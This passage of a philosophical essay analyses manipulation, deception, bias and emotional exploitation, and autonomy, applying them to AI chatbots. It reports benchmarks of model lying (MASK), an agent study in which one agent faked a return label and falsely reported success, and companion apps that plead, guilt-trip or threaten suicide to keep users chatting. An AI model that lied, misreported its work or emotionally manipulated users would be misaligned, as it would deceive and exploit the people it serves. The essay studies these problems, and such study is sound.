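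In one of Cohen's examples, someone who is in no hurry wants to go ahead of another person at a photocopier and asks, "May I use the Xerox machine, because I have to make some copies?" This is no reason to let her go first, since everyone uses the machine to make copies. But according to research that Cohen takes from a book by Robert Cialdini, the request works as well as saying that she is in a rush, and much better than giving no reason. If people let her go ahead because the word "because" leads them to believe she has a special need, she misleads them by implication. But if they respond to the form of the request without thinking about its content, they have no false belief, and bias exploitation is a better description of the trick.

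Another example depends on the order in which true details are reported. A man wants his boss to be furious with a colleague. He describes a blunder, knowing that the boss will immediately suspect her, and mentions only a few sentences later that someone else was responsible. By then the boss is angry, and the correction doesn't fully calm him. Cohen says that releasing true details in a strategic order is normally not deception. This example is less convincing than the photocopier example, because for a few sentences the boss believes something false, as the speaker planned. It might be better to call it a very short deception. Even so, the boss's anger, which is what the speaker wanted, lasts longer than the false belief.

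Cohen's third manipulator knows that a woman will do almost anything for people who flatter her. He needs her help, so he compliments her at every opportunity. He only compliments her on things he really admires, so he has told her nothing false.

However, she may not know why she is getting so many compliments. Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulation is always deceptive because manipulators conceal their intentions. Cohen replies that manipulation can work even when the manipulator's intentions are obvious, as in some seductions. He adds that concealing one's intentions often isn't deceptive, because no general norm requires people to disclose them.

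Bělohrad's argument does apply to some cases. A salesman who doesn't mention his commission may leave a customer without any belief about it, but if he encourages her to think that he is advising her as a friend, he is deceiving her. The flatterer could be doing the same. To include the remaining cases of hidden motives, Bělohrad would have to count every undisclosed motive as deception. Testing for deception would then require examining what the influencer was hiding, even when the target believed nothing false, and the concept of deception would lose much of its advantage over that of manipulation. It would still not cover manipulation that hides nothing. For example, a person who knows that a companion chatbot doesn't need anyone can still feel rude closing the app when the chatbot pleads with her to stay.

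### Deception without manipulation

Noggle's trickery view includes the converse claim that all deception is manipulation. Cohen's counterexample is the grumpy man who said "No clue!" to the passer-by.

Cohen expects a manipulator to study the target's mind, but the grumpy man's lie works without this because a listener ordinarily takes "no" to mean no. The passer-by reasons normally, though from false information. Manipulators also tend to give their target a part in some plan, whereas the grumpy man only wants to get rid of the passer-by.

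Noggle could reply that Cohen is describing skilful manipulation, and that a crude lie is simply an easy way to give someone a false belief. But most people would probably hesitate to call the grumpy man manipulative, which favours Cohen. For someone who wants to replace the concept, his case matters less than the photocopier case. If a company measures its chatbot's deception, it will count some brush-offs that nobody would call manipulation, but users would want to know about those too. Leaving out the photocopier and the sincere flattery is worse, because a company could train away every deceptive reply and still have a chatbot that manipulates people.

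### A formal definition for artificial agents

The concept of deception is difficult to apply to software because it involves intention. Francis Rhys Ward and others try to deal with this by using a definition that refers only to how an agent behaves and how it would behave if circumstances changed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains the definition with a small game.

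A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, but its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns a point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns two points if it is not attacked, and one more for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller therefore scores 3 if it retreats and is not attacked, 2 if it defends and is not attacked, 1 if it retreats and is attacked, and 0 if it defends and is attacked.

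| | Target does not attack | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller retreats | 3 | 1 |
| Weak signaller defends | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then gets one point for retreating and two for defending, so it defends, as a strong one does. The target can't do better by changing its own strategy, because all signallers defend and nine in ten of them really are strong. When a weak signaller defends and the target leaves it alone, the signaller has deceived the target, because three conditions hold:

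- **The target has a false belief.** An agent believes something, on this definition, if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. The target holds back, as it would from a signaller it had seen to be strong, and it would have attacked one it had seen to be weak. So it believes that the signaller is strong.
- **The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.** Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy once the outcome was guaranteed. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get three points instead of two. So it defends in order to prevent the attack.
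- **The signaller does not believe the same thing.** It would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't meet the test for believing that it is strong.

The last condition excludes honest mistakes, because an agent that passes on its own false belief does not count as deceiving. But like Isenberg's definition of a lie, it requires only that the agent not hold the belief it causes, so the signaller need not believe that it is weak. The condition about intention is also looser than the ordinary one because it concerns what the target does. An agent could count as a deceiver even if the target's false belief were a side effect of getting the decision it wanted.

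Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents. One existing method prevents a signaller from learning to influence the target at all, which made the signaller honest in the game above. The method failed in another game, where the signaller knows a number that the target has to guess and can score only through the target's guess. Without influence, the signaller learned nothing useful. The researchers' own method accepts a policy only if it isn't deceptive under the definition, and it produced a signaller that reported the number honestly. The precise definition let them remove deception while keeping honest influence. However, these games last one step, the target's strategy is fixed, and a computer can check every possible situation, whereas a conversation with a chatbot has no comparable list of moves and scores.

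### Definitions that leave intention out

Other researchers avoid the problem by defining deception through its effects. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls an AI system's behaviour deceptive if it systematically gives others false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth. This definition does not strictly require the system to have the goal of producing false beliefs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any output as deceptive if it systematically induces or maintains false beliefs.

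Shi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The chatbot might have lacked the facts and produced a plausible sentence. It might have had access to the contrary evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have been pursuing an objective that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. In each case, the user reads the same claim and may buy the same useless supplement, which is a good reason for a regulator to treat the cases alike.

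A notion of deception that doesn't require intention covers some odd cases, though. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a stick insect's body systematically gives predators false beliefs. Sunstein mentions people with memory disorders who fill the gaps with falsehoods they believe. A chatbot that invents a citation because it lacks the facts seems closer to them than to a liar. Intention also matters when developers try to fix the problem. Shi and colleagues themselves distinguish "behavioral" deception, a side effect of training, from "strategic" deception, which serves an objective. They recommend changing the training signals for behavioral deception and constraining the system's objectives for strategic deception.

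In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) propose a stricter definition, under which deception by an AI system must be intentional, aim to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour, and be likely to cause significant harm. They would test for intention by asking whether the system had other actions available, could recognise the outcome, predicted that its action would lead to it, and gained from it. The harm condition may suit a prohibition, but it combines deception with harmful steering, so a chatbot that told a harmless lie would not count as deceiving anyone.

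### Testing models for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model lies, separately from whether it is wrong. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. They then ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model identifies which version of the fact the model gives in each answer, and a program compares the versions. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers in cases without a consistent belief.

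Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic result in 86.4% of them. The test seems to measure something other than knowledge, because across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, and later scores vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives normalised honesty scores on MASK of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model.

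These figures can't establish that a model intended to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. But they write the intention into the scenarios and don't check whether the model has it. By contrast, the instructions for labelling answers in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) state that a contradiction alone is not enough evidence of deception.

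Smith and colleagues show why this matters with a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This is a lie under MASK's rule, but the model may have been writing fiction, and an actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to fool the audience. When the researchers asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, most found them much less plausible than prompts from real users. The researchers admit that the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

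When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model could recognise its statements as false. But an actor would also admit that his lines were false, so the result is only weak evidence about the model's intentions.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that they think its belief had changed. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said "I am Qwen", even though this contradicted its earlier belief. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence, but it is hard to be sure that the remaining prompts don't change beliefs too.

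Even when a model says something false that it doesn't believe, it may be doing so out of habit. Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out which, one could watch what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Applying Ward's definition to software requires similar evidence, since the definition depends on what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. MASK varies the pressure on a model but doesn't systematically vary what the model has reason to think about its listener.

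MASK also covers only explicit falsehoods, so the homeowner who truthfully reports ten years without repairs would pass. Shi and colleagues found that this gap is common in a survey of 50 benchmarks. All of them test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission. Only three touch on true statements that mislead, and none focuses on them. Lies are much easier to check for, because scoring an omission requires deciding what the model should have said, and scoring a misleading truth requires deciding what a listener would infer from it.

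*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these harder cases by testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Nine models were given simulated errands in applications such as email and shopping, in 477 variants of 257 tasks. Each variant puts the agent under some pressure, such as a limit on its searches or a threat to its future use, and has a counterpart without the pressure. A language model then compares the agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done, checking for false claims, evasive wording about a known problem, and omission of a known fact that the report should have disclosed.

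In one errand, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another emailed a text file it had written itself under the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The agent that sent the fake label got a higher score for completing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. GPT-6 Astra made few deceptive reports, and Claude Opus 5 made none in the runs where the judge reached a verdict. Role-play is a less likely explanation for a false report about an ordinary errand, but Zhang and colleagues say they are judging the reports and not the agent's "subjective intent".

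They also don't count a misleading statement as deception if the agent corrects it later. That is reasonable for errands, where the user mostly needs an accurate final report. But under this rule, the man who wanted his boss to be angry would not count as deceptive, because he always names the right person eventually.

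## Exploiting biases and exploiting emotions

A test for deception would miss someone who gets to use the photocopier first by saying that she has to make some copies. She relies on other people's habits of judgment, so bias exploitation might cover her case. The test would also miss a flatterer who means every compliment. He relies on the feelings of the person he flatters, so emotional exploitation might cover his case.

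### Three conditions for exploiting a bias

Relying on a predictable error or shortcut in judgment is too loose a test for bias exploitation, because people use shortcuts all the time and most of them do no damage. A stricter version has three conditions:

- People depart from some standard of good judgment, in a direction that an observer could predict.
- The influence works through that departure, so it would fail, or work less well, on someone who met the standard.
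- The influence is there because it works in this way. Someone may have designed it for the purpose, or a process such as training may have favoured it because it got results.

The last condition resembles the one that Pepp and her co-authors use for manipulative machines. Under this condition, software can count as exploiting a bias without having intentions, but accidents don't count.

Framing meets all three conditions fairly clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Both sentences report the same fact, so a patient whose choice depends on the wording is inconsistent, which is a fault by almost any standard. She might take the surgeon's wording as a hint about what he recommends, but then she is responding to the hint, not the odds. A surgeon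 who picks the wording to get her consent is exploiting a bias.

Defenders of such "nudges" point out that the surgeon has to use some wording or other. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Jones is on a crowded subway car where passengers can't help bumping into each other, and he takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The need for some wording doesn't by itself excuse the surgeon, just as the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones.

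Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard, is a less clear case. One of Cohen's manipulators sets a high, though not outrageous, asking price to raise the buyer's final offer. It is hard to say whether the buyer has made an error, because people with better houses generally ask for more, so a buyer who raises her offer a little may be learning something from the price. A researcher could separate the bias from the learning by telling some buyers that the seller drew the price at random. If a higher price still produced higher offers, those offers would be hard to defend as reasonable.

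Hidden fees can belong under either deception or bias exploitation. In Sunstein's example, a hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. A guest who books because she believes she will pay $200 has been deceived. If the website reveals the fees at the last step and she pays anyway, the hotel may be relying on her reluctance to waste the time she has spent choosing a room. Or she may have reasonably decided that another search wasn't worth the trouble. The hotel could test whether revealing the fees late sells more rooms by showing other guests the full $290 from the start. That comparison would measure the effect of the late disclosure, but it wouldn't establish that anyone had judged badly.

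### Does the cafeteria customer reason badly?

Noggle and Cohen's disagreement about the cafeteria that puts salad at eye level is also about what counts as judging badly. Noggle thinks customers who choose a dish because of its position fall short of rationality, while Cohen thinks they are sensibly saving effort.

Noggle originally meant his theory to cover only direct influence on a person, not changes to the person's surroundings. According to Cohen, Noggle later extended it to cases like the cafeteria, on the ground that influencing a choice by drawing attention to something irrelevant is a form of trickery.

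Cohen objects that this is inconsistent. Noggle doubts that a candidate's smart suit is manipulative, yet an interviewer who warms to the candidate because of it falls short of ideal judgment at least as badly as the customer does. The interviewer would also fail any standard strict enough for the customer to fail.

Noggle seems to be assessing the customer's particular choice, which was made for a reason that has nothing to do with food, while Cohen seems to be assessing the customer's general policy of not spending much thought on lunch. They could both be right, because a sensible policy will produce some choices with poor grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for theories on which manipulation interferes with people's response to reasons. It lists objective, subjective, procedural, ecological and several other notions of reason, and says that such theories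 are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose one. Anyone who uses the notion of bias exploitation has to make the same choice.

We could judge the shortcut by how well it serves people in the setting where they use it. Taking whatever is in front of you works well enough if the manager arranges the food at random or wants you to eat well, but less well if he puts the most profitable dish at eye level. By this standard, a manager who is after profit exploits a bias and one who cares about health may not, even though their customers think in the same way. Many people would welcome that result, but someone has to decide which lunch is better for the customer, and a customer who would have preferred lasagne may disagree that the salad was better. Whether a manager exploits a bias would then depend on a judgment about harm, which was supposed to be a separate matter.

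The same difficulty arises with the tendency to follow a crowd. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, observes that persuaders can exploit this tendency without deceiving anyone, and he thinks its use in Nazi Germany and in Jim Jones's People's Temple was clearly manipulative. "Bias exploitation" seems to describe these cases well. But following a crowd is often reasonable, as when a visitor to an unfamiliar town picks the busiest restaurant. The standard would have to explain why a full restaurant is some evidence of good food, while a hall full of obedient followers is poor evidence that their leader is right.

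### Fear and guilt that fit the facts

Emotional exploitation needs a separate definition because emotions can move people who haven't misjudged anything. The person may be poorly placed to resist the emotion, or the emotion may not fit the situation. Fear fits when it is roughly proportionate to a real danger, and guilt fits when the person has done something wrong and feels about as bad as the offence deserves.

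The Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election is a standard example of manipulation by fear. It shows a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear. Fear of nuclear war was reasonable in 1964, but whether fear of Goldwater was reasonable depends on how much more likely he was than Lyndon Johnson to start one, and a picture of a child is no evidence about that. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking also frighten people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that they are manipulative, even if the viewer learns nothing new from them. The test of fit explains the difference, since smoking is dangerous enough to warrant the fear.

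An emotion can also be unfitting when the person has no false beliefs. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew that it had no feelings and wanted to look after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described such machines as pushing people's "evolutionary buttons". If a companion chatbot gets its users to stay in the same way, correcting their beliefs won't help them much, and a test for deception won't detect the problem. This is the best reason for a separate notion of emotional exploitation. But people also cry over characters in novels, and few would call that a mistake, so the lack of a real object can't be enough to make an emotion unfitting.

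Guilt is harder to check against the facts than fear is. In the encyclopedia's example, Irving may not be manipulating Tonya by making her feel guilty if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. At the other extreme, Noggle gives the example of a spouse who induces inappropriate guilt to get their own way. Most family quarrels fall somewhere in between. If Tonya plans to miss her brother's birthday, she and Irving will probably disagree about how guilty she should feel for the same reasons they disagree about whether she should go.

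### Abusing an emotion that fits

Noggle thinks it doesn't seem manipulative to make people feel guilty about something clearly immoral. Cohen agrees that it usually isn't, but thinks someone can rebuke a neighbour for a real offence manipulatively, by rubbing it in. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, for what, in what language, and how hard the critic may try to make the criticism sink in. A critic can break these norms even when the neighbour ought to feel guilty.

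Noggle could answer that rubbing it in produces more guilt than the offence deserves, so the emotion no longer fits. This would cover a critic who goes on too long, but not one who waits until the guilt is useful to her. Suppose Ben once forgot to collect Ana's daughter from school. Ana says nothing until she is standing for election to the parents' committee, and then she reminds him, once and mildly. Ben votes for her out of guilt. His guilt fits what he did, but it is no reason to vote for her. The definition should therefore also take into account whether the emotion is relevant to the choice that someone is using it to influence.

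Cohen's beggar is a different case. He waits until a father is in an expensive chocolate shop with his children, when refusing would be most embarrassing. The father's sympathy is appropriate and bears directly on whether to give. The definition covers the beggar only because it includes emotions that a person is poorly placed to resist. That part of the definition is rather loose, since many honest requests for help also come at awkward moments.

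Cohen also describes a therapist who uses what Freud called transference. He quietly takes on the role of the patient's parent, so that she directs her childhood feelings of love towards him and reveals things she has been hiding. Noggle says a psychologist who conditions a patient to have desires that match her own beliefs is doing therapy, not manipulating her. Cohen thinks therapy can be manipulation too. The patient's love doesn't fit the therapist, so he meets the definition of emotional exploitation even if she recovers. But it sounds odd to say that a therapist who has cured his patient was exploiting her.

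### What "exploit" means

It sounds odd because "exploit" has several meanings. The weakest is just "use", as when a sailor exploits the wind. In this sense, the therapist exploits his patient's love, and the manager who puts salad at eye level exploits his customers' habits.

Some writers use "exploit" in a stronger sense, in which one can exploit only a vulnerability. Rudinow thought pressure was manipulative only if the manipulator aimed it at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. This describes a chatbot that pleads with a lonely person better than it describes the surgeon, because susceptibility to framing is too common to single anyone out (although the law often gives special protection to groups such as children). Renzo's manipulators, however, exploit people's capacity to act on reasons, which isn't a weakness.

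A product can also make its users vulnerable. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. Even if these people were not especially vulnerable when they signed up, they are now, and the company that controls the updates can take advantage of this.

On another view, exploitation requires an unfair gain. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Companions claimed to need the users' care and begged for their love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The paper introduces the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, benefiting the product at the user's expense. A study of 16 people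 can't establish how common this behavior is, but the suicide threat would be emotional exploitation in any of these senses.

If exploitation required unfair gain, neither the surgeon who frames the odds for his patient's own good nor the therapist would be exploiting anything. Yet people argue about whether each is a case of manipulation. It seems better to use "exploit" in the weak sense and to record separately whether the target was vulnerable and who gained. Researchers could then report those facts without first agreeing on what makes a gain unfair.

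### How companion apps respond when users say goodbye

The chatbot's "Please don't leave, I need you!" comes from a study that is a good test of these definitions because it includes several different tactics. De Freitas and colleagues opened fresh conversations or new accounts on each app, exchanged four pairs of messages and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The five apps that used manipulative replies did so at an average rate of 37.4%, but the rates varied widely: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. A language model played the user, so only the apps' side of what the abstract calls "real farewells" was real.

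In the experiment that followed, participants received either a plain reply to their goodbye or one of five tactics from the apps. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | none | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| User is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
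| Chatbot will suffer if the user leaves | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Language of physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Goodbye ignored | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

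The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers read a sample of 50 conversations for each tactic, all from people who had kept talking. Everyone in the sample who received this reply expressed curiosity. Only 2.1% of those who received the plea did, and 20.8% pushed back. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". De Freitas told Karpas that guilt and coercion also prolong conversations, but less than the fear of missing out does. Karpas suggests that this is because people often recognise heavy-handed tactics and become wary.

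It isn't obvious that the curious participants made a mistake. When a friend says she has one more thing to say, it is reasonable to wait. The researchers had chosen the line in advance from the apps' own replies, so the chatbot probably had nothing to add, and in that case the participants were curious because of a false belief. That would make the reply deceptive as well as emotionally exploitative. Politeness raises the question that divided Noggle and Cohen. Being polite to software achieves nothing in the particular case, but politeness is a good habit, and suspending it for chatbots would take some effort.

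The experiment has other limits. A message told participants that their time was up and that they would now send a farewell, so they did not decide to leave. People who leave for their own reasons, such as dinner on the stove, might behave differently. Participants also rated their emotions only after the conversation, when those who had stayed may have looked for a reason why. The study also can't establish whether the apps' replies meet the last condition for exploiting a bias. De Freitas and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such replies come from optimising the model, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The wellness app Flourish never used these tactics, which suggests that companies can avoid them, but this doesn't show that the other companies chose to use them.

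### A controlled test of curiosity

In June 2025, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether the hint about "one more thing" works only if the user has a relationship with the chatbot. They recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults, 1,160 of whom remained after comprehension checks. They randomly assigned each person to talk to the chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes, and to receive either the hint or a plain farewell at the end.

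The hint made people stay longer, send more messages and write more words. It worked about as well after 5 minutes as after 15. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who received it after the longer conversation rated their curiosity at 68, compared with 52 for those who received the plain farewell. Both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, at 57 and 58. The results after the shorter conversation were similar. So people seem to have stayed because they were curious, not because they expected to enjoy it.

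However, the researchers estimated that measured curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of the time people spent after the goodbye, whereas the same hint had added about 82 seconds in the earlier experiment. Ratings of curiosity and enjoyment were also closely correlated (0.74), so their effects are hard to separate. The same team ran both experiments, so this isn't an independent replication, and 15 minutes is too short to show how a plea might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

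In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined that they were using the app. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The plea raised their stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 out of 100, but the hint about "one more thing" did not change it significantly (43). A company would therefore have a poor sense of which tactics influence people most if it relied on complaints and cancellations. In a summary for a talk in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues add that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to continue out of curiosity. The tactic may work partly because people don't recognise it, which would make it covert but would not make it irrational to respond to it.

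### Whether the two notions are more precise

Suppose a company wants to know whether the "one more thing" reply exploits a bias. An experiment can measure how much longer people stay, and a better one could vary how curious they are. The company's records may show whether it kept the reply because it lengthened conversations. But neither the experiment nor the records can show whether the people who stayed were judging badly. Asking about bias exploitation is still better than asking whether the reply is "manipulative", because the company can answer most of the question with evidence and can see which part remains unanswered. If it also tests for framing, it can use consistency as the standard, which hardly anyone will object to.

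Emotional exploitation is less precise. When an emotion rests on a false belief, we can usually tell from the facts whether it fits, but a good test for deception would often cover the same case. Emotional exploitation mostly adds cases like the Tamagotchi, where someone has to decide how much concern is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If some appeals to emotion count as rational, we have to ask which ones are manipulative, which is close to our original question.

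A developer could avoid this problem by adopting a rule, such as that a chatbot must never claim to need its user. Different raters applying the rule to the same conversations would probably agree. But a user who knows her companion is software, and likes it to say that it misses her, could reasonably deny that anyone is exploiting her.

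## Violating autonomy and steering people to harm

A woman who likes her companion chatbot to say that it misses her may be right that nobody is exploiting her. Her sister could still worry that the app has too much control over her life, or that the woman was happier before she downloaded it. The first worry is about autonomy and the second is about harm, and both would make sense whether the app had lied to her, flattered her or been good company.

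Deception, bias exploitation and emotional exploitation are means of influencing people. An autonomy violation is a wrong done to a person, and harmful steering is influence with a bad outcome. Because the five notions describe different aspects of influence, several can apply to the same act. For example, one message from a chatbot can deceive its user, violate her autonomy and leave her worse off. Researchers who made raters choose a single label for the message would lose information.

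*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) likewise discusses how AI assistants influence people separately from the harms that may result. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) thinks it important to distinguish what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Violating autonomy and doing harm are both answers to the second question, and the amount of harm also bears on whether the influence was justified.

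### Capacity, exercise and right

Autonomy is self-government, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Joel Feinberg distinguished at least four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over oneself. Few people may ever reach the ideal, so it is a poor standard for judging ordinary influence. The other three matter here because someone can interfere with one without affecting the others.

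The capacity for autonomy is a lasting ability. Philosophers usually say that it requires competence, such as the ability to think rationally and control oneself, and authenticity, the ability to reflect on one's desires and accept them as one's own. Most adults have this capacity, although they may lack it in one part of their lives, as some addicted smokers do. If Irving spent years getting Tonya to doubt her own judgment, he might damage her capacity, but a single guilt trip probably wouldn't.

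A person exercises the capacity for autonomy in particular choices. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes someone who exercises it effectively as being in the condition of autonomy. Suppose a shopper buys a bad camera because of fake reviews. She is as capable of running her life as she was before, but somebody has interfered with this choice.

The right to autonomy concerns who has the authority to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* explains that when people claim autonomy over some part of their lives, they deny that anyone else may control what they do there without their authorisation. A surgeon who performs an extra operation on a sedated patient without asking her violates this right, even though he may leave her capacity to decide intact and she made no choice that he could have distorted.

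### Why hidden influence might undermine autonomy

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, argue that the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy. To be autonomous, a person only has to be able to give a rough account of her reasons if asked, and stand by them. She doesn't have to reflect on everything she does. If she knows that a friend is trying to influence her, she can weigh this as one more fact, and she can resist. She can't do so when the influence is hidden. Hidden influence undermines her competence, because she is deliberating about a situation that someone has arranged without her knowledge. It may also lead her to a decision that she couldn't endorse as her own, which undermines the decision's authenticity.

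Their clearest example is an advertisement designed to look like a news article. Readers trust it as they would journalism, and have to be unusually alert to notice the mistake. However, influence isn't hidden merely because people don't know the psychology behind it. Most smokers can guess why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. But if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there so that smokers would take up drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated.

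Susser and colleagues compare two groups of friends to show that hidden influence can be wrong even when it helps. In both cases you love martinis but ought not to drink. One group parades fine martinis in front of you until you give in. They tempted you, but you knew what they were doing, so the decision was yours. The other group knows that you worry about your weight. When they hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. You admit this is the better result, but Susser and colleagues think these friends manipulated you by secretly redirecting your decision-making.

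Susser and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity, but neither group of friends has damaged your capacity. The argument is about how you exercised it on one evening. That also explains why Susser and colleagues think people can be manipulated into a choice they would have made anyway, since hidden influence can interfere with how someone decides without changing the choice.

Some of Susser and colleagues' other claims make more sense as claims about a right. They say that manipulative practices are concerning even when they fail. One of their examples is Uber's app, which has told drivers trying to log off that they were only $10 short of earning $330. The figure is arbitrary, and the message plays on people's preoccupation with goals. If a driver logs off anyway, the message has affected neither his capacity nor his choice, but he could still object that Uber had no business trying to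 influence him that way. Susser and colleagues also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might choose better. His point is that it matters who decides, which supports a right to decide at least as well as it supports concern for a capacity.

### Can someone be manipulated and still be autonomous?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to a companion article by the same three authors. They object to the step from "this technology is manipulative" to "this technology undermines autonomy". They think the concept of manipulation doesn't include loss of autonomy, so someone has to investigate whether a particular manipulative technology undermines it. Similarly, even if most bottles were plastic, someone would have to look at a particular bottle to find out whether it is. By contrast,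 anyone who knows that a man is a bachelor knows that he is unmarried, because the concept of a bachelor includes being unmarried.

Klenk and Hancock support this with an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose maker values autonomy above everything else. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have influenced them, and gives them chances to revise their motives. In doing so, it relies partly on what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. One heavy user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and starts training for a triathlon. She understands her reasons and endorses her new life, so she meets the usual conditions for autonomy. Yet they have a nagging sense that she has given up too much of her life to the app, and they think it manipulates her.

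Many readers won't share that reaction. Cordula uses Breakthrough to become more autonomous, and it works fairly openly. It doesn't fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, so the example can't refute a claim about manipulation in that sense. Klenk and Hancock admit that, on their opponents' definitions, it is hard to see how manipulation could occur without a loss of autonomy. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "manipulation".

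Their more general argument doesn't depend on Cordula. If someone endorses an action, we can ask whether her reasons for endorsing it are her own, then ask the same about the reasons behind those reasons, and so on without end. Manipulation could have entered at any step. Hardly anyone would be autonomous under a theory that required every step to be free of manipulation, but a theory that required this only up to some point would allow a person to be both manipulated and autonomous.

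The same regress has long troubled philosophers who define autonomy as endorsing one's own desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them respond by requiring that the person's reflection itself be free of distorting influences or have the right kind of history. With this condition, early manipulation does reduce autonomy. But they then have to say which influences distort reflection, and that is very close to saying which influences are manipulative. The encyclopedia's opening definition of autonomy refers to motives that are not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Replacing "manipulation" with "autonomy violation" may therefore rely on the concept it was supposed to replace.

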